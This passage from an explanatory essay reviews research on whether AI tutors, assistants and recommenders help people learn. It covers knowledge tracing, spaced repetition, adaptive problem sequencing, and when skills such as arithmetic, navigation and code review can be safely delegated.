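This is a good reason not to rely on guardrails alone, but they can be useful even if pupils can get around them. If having to ask for the complete answer puts some people off, a tutor that gives hints by default could help even when a better-known chatbot is easy to open. Schools can also give pupils a reason to practise by testing them without AI.

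At work, people often don't want to learn the task they are doing. Someone filling in a tax return wants it to be correct, and a series of guiding questions would waste her time. A design that works in an experiment won't help people who stop using it. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes a researcher, Riva, who says that ordinary users "typically abandon systems that impose cognitive demands" but expects professionals in medicine and law to tolerate some friction.

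Maier and colleagues agree that an assistant should simply complete such tasks. They suggest that when the user's aim is unclear, the assistant explain the relevant idea and then ask whether she wants to try the problem or see the full solution. The question takes a few seconds to answer, but it would soon become annoying if it came with every request. An employer could turn it on only for trainees, and only for tasks they will later have to do or check themselves.

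## Can a recommender be built to teach?

An assistant can ask whether a user wants to learn, but a recommender usually has to choose an item before she has said anything. To choose items that help her learn, it has to estimate what she already knows and predict how much each item would teach her. Its developers also need a way to test those predictions.

The sourdough ranker had only completion rates. Adding a figure for how much the average finisher learns would help, but the ranker would need a separate figure for each person, because an exercise on flour-to-water ratios teaches nothing to a baker who can already calculate them.

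### Estimating what someone knows

Since the 1990s, tutoring software has estimated what pupils know with a method called *Bayesian knowledge tracing*. It assumes that a pupil either has or hasn't learned a skill, and after each answer it updates the probability that she has learned it. An answer is imperfect evidence because pupils sometimes guess right or make mistakes on things they know.

Suppose the software puts the chance that a pupil can add fractions at 40 per cent. Pupils who have the skill get 90 per cent of problems right, and those who don't still guess 20 per cent right. Each problem also gives a pupil who lacks the skill a 20 per cent chance of learning it. If she gets the next problem right, the software updates its estimate as follows:

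1. The chance that she had the skill and answered correctly is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. The chance that she lacked it and guessed correctly is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12.
2. The probability that she had the skill is therefore 0.36/(0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75.
3. She may also have learned it from this problem, which raises the estimate to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.80.

A wrong answer would have lowered the estimate to 0.26. A second right answer would raise it from 0.80 to 0.96, and a tutor that moves on at 0.95 would then start a new skill.

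The same numbers can be used to predict how much she would gain from another fractions problem. At the start, it would raise her chance of having the skill by 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 on average. Once that chance reaches 0.96, another problem would add less than 0.01, so a recommender that ranked by predicted gain would pick something else.

The method fails if the pupil pastes each problem into a chatbot. Pupils who can't add fractions might then get 90 per cent right too, and the calculation in step 2 becomes 0.36/(0.36 + 0.54) = 0.40. That is the same estimate as before she answered, so her right answer is no evidence of her skill. Software that still assumed a 20 per cent guessing rate would mark her as finished with fractions after two copied answers.

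### When to bring something back

Basic knowledge tracing also assumes that people never forget what they have learned. Language apps can't assume this, so many of them schedule reviews with a model of forgetting. Settles and Meeder (2016), in *A Trainable Spaced Repetition Model for Language Learning*, describe the one they built for the language app Duolingo. The probability *p* of recalling a word is

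*p* = 2^(−Δ/*h*)

where Δ is the time since the person last practised the word and *h* is its *half-life*, the time it takes for the chance of recall to fall to one half.

The Leitner system, an older flashcard method, in effect doubles a word's half-life after every right answer and halves it after every wrong one. Suppose a tourist learning Portuguese has got *polvo* (octopus) right three times and wrong once, starting from a half-life of one day. The word's half-life is now 2^(3 − 1) = 4 days. Her chance of remembering it is 71 per cent after two days, 50 per cent after four and 25 per cent after eight. An app set to review the word when her chance falls to 80 per cent would do so after about 1.3 days. If she gets it right then, the half-life doubles to eight days and the next review can wait about 2.6 days.

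Settles and Meeder kept this formula but estimated the effect of each right and wrong answer from 12.9 million records of Duolingo practice. Their predictions of how much people would recall were off by 12.8 percentage points on average, compared with 23.5 for the Leitner system. Predicting the average recall rate every time would have been off by 17.5 points.

A scheduler also has to identify which words a person is about to forget, and the model did this poorly. Its AUC (0.5 is chance) was 0.54, about the same as the Leitner system's. Settles and Meeder attribute this partly to people recalling most words correctly, which left little for any model to distinguish.

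### Tests that measured use

Duolingo then tested the model on its users, but measured whether they came back the next day rather than what they remembered. In a six-week test with almost a million students, the model made no significant difference to overall return visits compared with the Leitner system, and it reduced returns to practice sessions by 7.3 per cent. The drop could be good or bad for learning, since some students had been practising words they already knew just to keep their progress bars full.

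In a second test, with 3.3 million students, daily return visits were 12 per cent higher with a revised version of the new model than with the first version. The first version had frustrated students because its estimates made some words seem to fade however often they were practised. Part of the 12 per cent gain therefore came from fixing a fault the researchers had introduced. Neither test shows whether students learned more.

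A trial in a children's reading app has the same limitation. *Personalized Recommendations in EdTech* (Agrawal, Athey and colleagues, 2022) reports on Freadom, an app with illustrated English stories for Indian children aged 3 to 12. For two weeks, a randomly chosen group saw personalised recommendations in one section of the app, while the others saw stories editors had picked for their grade. The recommender predicted which stories each child would engage with from what that child and others had read before. It scored engagement as 1 for finishing a story, 0.5 for starting but not finishing it, and 0.3 for clicking on its description.

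Engagement rose by about 60 per cent in the personalised section, though some of that might have come from children using the rest of the app less. Across the whole app, engagement rose by 14 per cent (standard error 7). Children with unusual tastes gained most, probably because editors choose stories for typical readers. The trial included only children who had already looked at 60 or more stories, so it doesn't show what personalisation would do for newcomers.

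Agrawal and colleagues say they had no measure of learning. More reading is a better sign of progress than more time on a video site, since children become better readers partly by reading. But the extra stories could have been easier or replaced a book at home. Most stories in the app end with a quiz, so after such a trial researchers could fairly easily give both groups the same unfamiliar story and quiz.

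### Tests that measured learning

Researchers have been trying to use computers to choose the order of lessons since the 1960s. Most recent attempts use *reinforcement learning*, in which software learns from data which choices tend to lead to a reward, such as a higher test score. Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill (2019) reviewed about 40 controlled experiments that compared lesson orders learned this way with simpler ones. In 21 of them, the learned order beat every alternative, usually on a final test or on the time students needed to master the material. Four others found a benefit only for weaker students, four had mixed results, ten found no significant difference, and one found that a simpler order did better.

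The success of learned schedules depended on the material. They came out ahead in 11 of 14 experiments on separate facts such as foreign words, where researchers could build on good theories of memory. Two of the other three experiments used a model that ignored forgetting. But when topics depended on one another, as they do in most school subjects, no experiment showed that a learned order was clearly better than all the alternatives. With such topics, the software has to work out how each one affects the next, which takes far more data.

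The experiments that favored a learned order also often used weak comparisons. Of the 24 that found a benefit for all or some students, 17 compared the learned order only with a random one or with other orders that had no record of working well. Results were worse in classrooms than in laboratories. Only three of 15 classroom experiments found that the learned order was better overall, perhaps because pupils also learn from teachers and homework that the software has no data on.

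Doroudi and his colleagues had themselves failed to improve learning in two experiments with a fractions tutor. Before one experiment, they checked their plan against several models of how pupils learn, and all the models predicted a gain. But the new pupils were quite different from the pupils whose data was used to build the models. A model's forecast therefore can't replace a test on real learners.

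*Reinforcement Learning for the Adaptive Scheduling of Educational Activities*, by Bassen and colleagues, describes a later system that chose assignments in an online course and aimed to increase measured learning gains. Its reward was based on each learner's score after the course minus the score before it, according to *Optimizing Representations and Policies for Question Sequencing using Reinforcement Learning*. The system compared well with two other ways of assigning work when the researchers considered learning gains, the number of assignments and dropout together. This does not establish that people learned more, since a system can do well on that combination by saving time.

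#### Five months of Python in Taipei

The best recent evidence comes from *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which analysed results for 770 pupils taking a five-month Python course in ten Taipei high schools. The team includes Hamsa and Osbert Bastani, who also worked on the Turkish and chess experiments. All pupils had the same lessons and chatbot, which avoided giving answers until a pupil had made a real effort. Software chose the difficulty of each new problem for a random half of the pupils, while the rest got a fixed sequence from easy to hard.

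The software estimated each pupil's starting level, learning speed and likely ceiling, partly by using a language model to judge how many of the pupil's attempts were serious and whether the pupil had asked the chatbot for explanations or just for answers. Ordinary knowledge tracing would have worked badly because beginners rarely write a correct program at the first attempt, often just because of a typing error. The software then simulated many possible sequences of problems and gave the pupil the first problem from the best one.

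Pupils with the adaptive sequence scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a final exam taken on paper without devices (95 per cent confidence interval about 0.02 to 0.28). Beginners gained 0.22, while pupils who already knew some Python gained almost nothing. Pupils with the adaptive sequence completed about as many problems as the others, but spent more time and made more attempts. Chung and colleagues think this extra effort explains the gain, though they can't rule out other causes.

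The paper also says that the gain equals six to nine months of schooling by some estimates. This conversion assumes that pupils normally improve by 0.20 to 0.30 standard deviations a year, a figure for schooling in general that may not apply to an exam on one short course. The result is still impressive because the comparison group also had a carefully designed tutor. The trial shows that choosing problems well adds to the benefit of a tutor, but it had no group without a chatbot, so it doesn't show how much the whole system teaches.

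### Choosing when to give advice

A similar method can select what kind of help to give. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two sets of exercises suited a fictional person, such as an overweight cook who wanted to become more flexible. For each question, the system could recommend an answer and explain it, give only a relevant fact, offer advice on request, or give no help.

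The researchers first recorded how 142 people did with randomly chosen help, then used these records to find the best choice for each situation. The reward was

*r* = (1 − λ)*p* + λ*d*

where *p* is 1 if the person gets the current question right and *d* is 1 if she later gets a question on the same idea right without AI. Setting λ to 0 produced a policy for accuracy, and setting it to 1 produced a policy for learning.

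In two experiments, with 316 and 964 people, those given the accuracy policy made better decisions than those who always saw a recommendation with an explanation. But the researchers had given the system information about when its advice was wrong, so it could withhold that advice, whereas a real assistant has to estimate when it is wrong.

Learning was harder to improve. In the first experiment, people with a low need for cognition did better on the final unaided questions after the learning policy than after the accuracy policy, but no better than those who had always seen recommendations. People with a high need for cognition learned about the same amount under every policy. In the larger second experiment, the learning policy had no significant advantage over any other for either group.

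Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the second experiment gave people too little practice, and that the explanations taught facts about exercise but not how to weigh one need against another. If none of the four kinds of help teaches much, a policy that chooses among them won't teach much either. People's impressions of how much they learned were also unreliable. In the second experiment, those with a high need for cognition felt they had learned more with the accuracy policy than with the learning policy, although their test scores did not differ significantly.

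### When people won't pick the useful item

Pupils on a course have to do the next problem, but people using a video site can ignore a recommendation. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, give each item two values for each user. *Enrichment* is what she gets out of it, and *temptation* is its immediate pull. She picks whichever option has the highest score:

choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

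Her options include whatever else she could be doing. The table uses invented values, with λ = 0.25 representing someone who gives in to temptation easily.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long documentary | 9 | 2 | 3.75 |
| Lively science clip | 5 | 5 | 5.00 |
| Cat video | 2 | 9 | 7.25 |
| *Elsewhere:* scrolling another app | 1 | 6 | 4.75 |
| *Elsewhere:* revising for an exam | 10 | 3 | 4.75 |

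If she would otherwise be scrolling another app, recommending the documentary is useless because she will ignore it and get 1. Recommending the science clip gets her 5, but adding the cat video to the list does harm because she will choose it and get only 2. If she would otherwise be revising, the documentary is the best recommendation because she will ignore it and keep revising.

A platform seldom knows what else the user could be doing, so it must work with probabilities. Anwar and colleagues prove that, in their model, the best strategy is to recommend the item with the highest expected enrichment in that round, counting what she would get elsewhere if she turned it down. If scrolling and revising were equally likely, expected enrichment would be 5.5 for the documentary and 5 for the clip. To estimate the values, they combine clicks with ratings, assuming that people think more about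 enrichment when they rate something than when they choose it. They also propose surveying people about what they do off the platform.

The strategy beat the simpler rankers it was compared with, but only in simulations. One simulation used real film ratings from the site MovieLens, but the researchers had to invent the records of which films had been recommended to people. The simulated users also followed the model's own assumptions about how people choose. Enrichment means whatever users value, which could be entertainment, so a platform that wanted to teach would have to replace it with measured gains in skill. A company that earns money from viewing time also has little reason to make recommendations meant to get people to leave.

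### Small changes to ordinary feeds

A video site could add a short task after an explanatory video without changing how it ranks videos. Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer (2025), in *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding*, tested such a task with trainee primary teachers in Germany. The trainees watched a seven-and-a-half-minute video about energy, and a randomly chosen half then had 30 minutes to apply the video's four main ideas to new cases, such as a car driving uphill.

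The task made people less sure of themselves but no more knowledgeable. Their rating of their own understanding fell from 3.60 to 3.30 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.59 for those who only watched. On a 20-question test, the groups scored 49 and 50 per cent. People doing the task seem to have received no corrections before the test, which may be why half an hour of work didn't teach them more.

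Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer conclude that the task reduced an illusion of understanding. Lower confidence was probably more realistic for people who got half the questions wrong. They also report that belief and test scores correlated more strongly after the task (0.36, against 0.21 without it), but with groups this size the difference could easily be due to chance. The benefit would come later, if people who feel less sure then study more, but the experiment didn't test that.

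A second study compared this task with an easier one in which people only repeated what the video had said. The harder task lowered confidence more. Both task groups scored higher on the test than people who had only watched, but they had also known more at the start. All three groups improved by 16 to 20 percentage points, and those who had only watched improved the most. Only 48 people in total took the follow-up test about a month later, too few to say much about lasting effects.

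Feeds could also rank by what people say they want instead of by what they click. Anwar and colleagues describe a study of Twitter by Milli and colleagues in which people were more satisfied with political posts chosen this way and felt fewer negative emotions. Those are good reasons to make the change, but they aren't evidence of learning.

More variety is a plausible remedy for the narrowing that left most people in the alien experiment without a single example of some categories. Personalisation also reduced the variety of what people played on Spotify, according to a randomised experiment cited by Agrawal and colleagues. But that experiment measured listening rather than learning, and the alien experiment didn't try adding variety back to a personalised feed. Variety could also backfire if people skip the unfamiliar items. To find out, a site could reserve one in ten recommendations for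 parts of a subject that a user hasn't seen, and do this for a random half of its users. A month later, it could ask both halves a few questions about the whole subject.

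## Does losing a skill matter if the system is always there?

Building a recommender or an assistant that teaches takes extra work, which is worthwhile only if people need the skill themselves. Most adults have stopped doing long division, and many no longer find addresses on a paper map, but few of them seem worse off. If an assistant will always be available, it isn't obvious why anyone should care how well people perform without it.

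### The case for letting skills go

Tools have always replaced skills. Engineers stopped using log tables once they had calculators, and nobody thinks their bridges are worse for it. A fair test of a carpenter lets her use a saw. By the same reasoning, the probability student's real score is the eighteen out of twenty she got with the assistant, not the eight she got without it, because she will rarely have to work without it.

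Handing over a task also frees effort for other things. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) describes a study by Johannsen and Rouse in which pilots reported planning more deeply during aircraft emergencies when the autopilot was flying. In abnormal environmental conditions, however, they reported planning less deeply with the autopilot on, presumably because it was dealing with the conditions for them. So people only sometimes use the freed effort to think harder about the same problem.

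#### Calculators

Researchers have tested part of this argument in schools. *Improving Mathematics in Key Stages Two and Three* (Hodgen, Foster et al., 2018) compares two meta-analyses of calculator use, Hembree and Dessart (1986) and Ellington (2003), which together cover 133 studies. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much better pupils did if they had learned with calculators.

| | Hembree and Dessart | Ellington |
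|---|---|---|
| Calculation, tested without calculators | +0.14 | −0.02 |
| Calculation, tested with calculators | +0.64 | +0.41 |
| Problem solving | +0.20 | +0.22 |

Pupils who learned with calculators did better when they could use one and no worse when they couldn't, but the Turkish pupils with GPT Base did worse once they lost it. One likely reason is that the calculator users still had arithmetic lessons. According to Brookings (2016), an American think tank, such studies compare groups that followed the same curriculum. A calculator also does less than a chatbot. A pupil using a calculator to work out how many 50-seat buses will carry 130 children still has to realise that she should divide, and that 2.6 buses means three.

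The results were worse for younger children. Hembree and Dessart found that calculators lowered scores by 0.15 standard deviations among nine- and ten-year-olds. In an international comparison from 2007, pupils of about that age did worse in countries that let them use calculators freely, while 13- and 14-year-olds did better. Countries differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. There is also little evidence on whether skills last. In her earlier dissertation, *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes* (2000), Ellington found too few data to draw conclusions about retention and couldn't analyse transfer at all.

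#### Satellite navigation

Drivers who use satellite navigation (GPS) may be a better comparison, because no teacher makes them practise without it. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, tested 50 regular drivers in virtual mazes without GPS. Those with more lifetime hours of GPS use noticed fewer landmarks (a correlation of −0.26) and drew worse maps of the maze (−0.22). A correlation of −0.22 means that GPS experience accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in map scores. GPS use was not significantly linked to six of the eleven measures.

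Three years later, the researchers retested 13 of the drivers. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime had declined more at drawing maps (−0.52). Dahmani and Bohbot conclude that GPS caused the decline, and that bad navigators weren't just using it more, because heavy users did not rate their sense of direction lower. But this rating was a poor guide to ability. In one maze, people who thought they had a good sense of direction did slightly worse on the test of spatial memory. Weak navigators may therefore rely on GPS without knowing they are weak.

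Larger reviews suggest that any loss is small. *GPS use and navigation ability* (Miola, Muffato and colleagues, 2024) combined the available studies and found that people who used GPS more knew their surroundings less well and had a worse sense of direction, but that GPS use had only a limited effect on wayfinding. PsyPost describes these associations as very weak, and Miola and colleagues rated 69 per cent of the studies at moderate or high risk of bias. *Video gaming, but not reliance on GPS, is associated with spatial navigation* (Yavuz, He and colleagues, 2024) found no link between reliance on GPS and navigation performance. For most drivers, arriving on time is probably worth having a slightly worse mental map.

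### When the system fails

Losing a skill can matter, for one reason, because people can lose access to the system. A phone can run out of battery, a company can raise its prices, and an examiner can forbid AI. People who have relied on the assistant may then do worse than if they had never had it, as in the experiments by Liu and colleagues.

How much losing a skill matters depends on what happens when the system fails. Bainbridge's discussion of power plants and aircraft suggests three cases. If a process can stop safely and cheaply, it should stop automatically, and nobody needs the skill to take over. If it can go disastrously wrong within seconds, only an automatic response will help, because no person could react in time. Human skill matters most when the process can't stop but leaves someone time to act, as with an aircraft in the air.

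Most of what people ask an assistant to do can wait if the assistant fails. Suppose that keeping up a skill takes ten minutes of practice a week, or almost nine hours a year. If the assistant fails on two days a year and lacking the skill adds an hour of work each time, the practice takes almost nine hours to save two. The practice is still worthwhile for an anaesthetist, because one hour without the skill could kill a patient.

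### Who catches the mistakes?

Even a system that is always available can be wrong, and someone has to notice when it is. Bainbridge argued that automation takes away the practice people need to do this. A plant operator who used to control a process by hand now watches a computer do it, and her skill fades. When she has to take over, she may overcorrect, making the output swing above and below its target. She then can't easily tell whether a fault in the plant or her own lack of practice is causing the swings. She also usually takes over because something unusual has happened, which requires more skill than normal operation.

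Bainbridge also worried about the next generation of operators. The first automated plants relied on people who had learned by controlling plants manually, and later operators would not have that experience. Evidence from endoscopists is mixed on whether experts lose skill through automation, and there is hardly any evidence on trainees.

More practice could solve this part of the problem. Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control briefly in each shift, or train on a simulator. The most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, since their operators get the least practice on the job.

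Bainbridge raised another problem that practice doesn't solve. Companies install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check it. She called this "an impossible task" if the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, because the operator can't check its decisions by making them independently.

A reviewer who is less accurate than an assistant can still catch its mistakes if she has time to investigate. Suppose the assistant gets 990 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions right, and the reviewer working alone gets 90 per cent right. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree 108 times, and the reviewer will be wrong in 99 of those cases and the assistant in nine. Overruling the assistant each time would lower accuracy from 99 to 90 per cent. But if she can settle each disagreement with a measurement or a test,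 she will catch nine of its ten mistakes.

This method saves her no work, because she has to make all 1,000 decisions herself. It may also catch few mistakes, because the assistant may fail mainly on questions that are hard for people too. If she gets right only two of the ten questions the assistant got wrong, she will have to investigate about a hundred disagreements to catch two mistakes. A reviewer whose system outperforms her therefore needs a way to check it that takes less work and is more reliable than making the decisions again herself.

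#### Noticing a wrong answer

Checking an answer can take a different skill from producing it. In *When calculators lie*, LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) gave students an on-screen calculator programmed to show some wrong answers. One problem asked how old a grandmother born in 1942 was in 1994, though some students saw only the subtraction. When the calculator showed 60 instead of 52, 21 per cent of the students who used it entered the right answer anyway or repeated the calculation. On a harder division problem with a proportionally equal error, only 7 per cent did.

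In a second experiment, the researchers made the errors much larger, so that the grandmother's age came out as 114. Even then, only 61 per cent of students reacted to that error, and only 15 per cent to the one in the division problem. Students were more likely to react when the problems described real situations. Those who were better with numbers used the calculator as much as the others but were more likely to notice its errors. In a third experiment, the chance of a prize for doing well did not make people more suspicious.

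People don't need to be good at subtraction to doubt a calculator result that makes a grandmother 114 years old. It helps to have a rough idea of the answer and a habit of comparing it with the screen. Hodgen and colleagues recommend teaching pupils to estimate for this reason. A school that wants pupils to catch a calculator's mistakes should perhaps spend less time on long division and more on estimation.

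#### Reviewing code that a machine wrote

In software, people already review a lot of work they didn't do. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September, with engineers increasingly directing and reviewing. TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026) also reports a 45-fold rise in productivity. If that means 45 times as much code per engineer, someone who used to write 100 lines a day is now responsible for 4,500, which is more than anyone can read closely every day.

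Writing code by hand may be a skill that many people can delegate. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its programming tool. People usually decided what to do and left the method to Claude. On coding tasks, people in other occupations succeeded almost as often as software engineers, but people who knew more about the subject of the task succeeded more often. However, the study measured success by evidence such as finished work or passing tests, and a program can pass every test and still contain a security flaw that the tests don't cover.

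Finding such a flaw takes other skills. In its account of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, Anthropic predicts that remembering the exact form of commands will matter less, but considers debugging, reading code and understanding concepts the most important skills for overseeing AI. Developers who had used an assistant in the experiment fell furthest behind in debugging.

Programmers have an advantage over Bainbridge's plant operators because they can usually run a program before anyone depends on it. They can also have other AI systems write tests and look for faults. But someone then has to notice when the checking fails, much as Bainbridge asked who would notice a broken alarm. If the AI system checking the code has the same weaknesses as the one that wrote it, both may miss the same mistake.

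Bainbridge's argument therefore supports keeping some skills but not all. People can't supervise work they don't understand, and they seem to need practice to understand it. But when a system outperforms its reviewers, practising the task the old way won't help them find most of the remaining mistakes. Not every user needs to be a good supervisor, either. A company with 100 engineers might need only ten who can trace a deep fault. Those ten still have to learn somewhere, and employers have the most reason to give AI assistants the easy tasks that beginners used to learn from.

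### Skills that lead to other skills

People may also need a simple skill to learn a harder one. A pupil who has to work out 7 × 8 while solving an equation can lose track of the equation. Liu and colleagues chose fractions for their experiments partly because earlier research had found that children who struggle with fractions tend to have trouble with later mathematics. That correlation may exist because the same children find all mathematics hard. The harm from calculators among nine- and ten-year-olds fits the argument better, since children of that age are still learning arithmetic.

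But children can still learn the simple skill when they have the tool. In a project in England described by Hodgen and colleagues, primary schools gave pupils calculators throughout and also taught them to calculate in their heads and to decide when a calculator was worth using. In a follow-up study, these pupils understood arithmetic better than a comparison group, were more fluent at it, and used calculators less.

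Some skills that once seemed basic have turned out not to be, such as using log tables, which students no longer need to learn trigonometry. Programmers may still need to practice writing loops by hand before they can design a large system. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning beginners to learn with or without that practice, then comparing how well they learn design. Until researchers run that experiment, teachers have good reason to be cautious with beginners, who can't yet judge which skills they will need.

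### Wanting to understand

Some people want to be able to do things themselves, even when a machine does them better. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. She thought operators without the skill to take over had one of the worst kinds of job, boring but with a lot of responsibility. Skill also gave workers status, which they lost when their job became watching a screen.

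Losing a skill can matter even if the system is always available and never makes mistakes, because people care about having some skills themselves. Chess engines have been better than people for decades, and people still take lessons. But this reason applies only to skills that a person cares about. Someone who hates tax forms can reasonably let an assistant do her taxes for the rest of her life. An employer may also not want to pay for skills that its staff would merely like to keep.

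### Which skills to keep

People can let a skill go if they don't need it to notice serious mistakes or to learn something else they want to know, and if they can wait or find another way when the system fails. Otherwise they should probably keep the skill, although not always in its old form.

| | Example | How to test it | What false confidence costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills people can delegate | Finding a new address with GPS | See how well they do with the tool | They don't arrange a backup |
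| Skills people need for checking | Estimating an answer, debugging | Plant mistakes and count how many they catch without rejecting good work | They approve work that is wrong |
| Skills people need for further learning | Fractions before algebra | Test them without the tool before they move on | They move on too early |

The same skill can belong in different rows for different people. An adult splitting a restaurant bill can delegate the division. An auditor needs enough of a feel for numbers to notice when a total is ten times too large, and a nine-year-old needs to learn how division works.

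False confidence does harm in every row, but it is probably easiest to correct when people have delegated the skill. A driver who wrongly thinks she can manage without GPS will find out the first time her phone dies. A pupil who moves on from fractions too early may later think algebra is the problem. A reviewer who overrates her own skill may never find out, because the mistakes she misses look like correct work to her.
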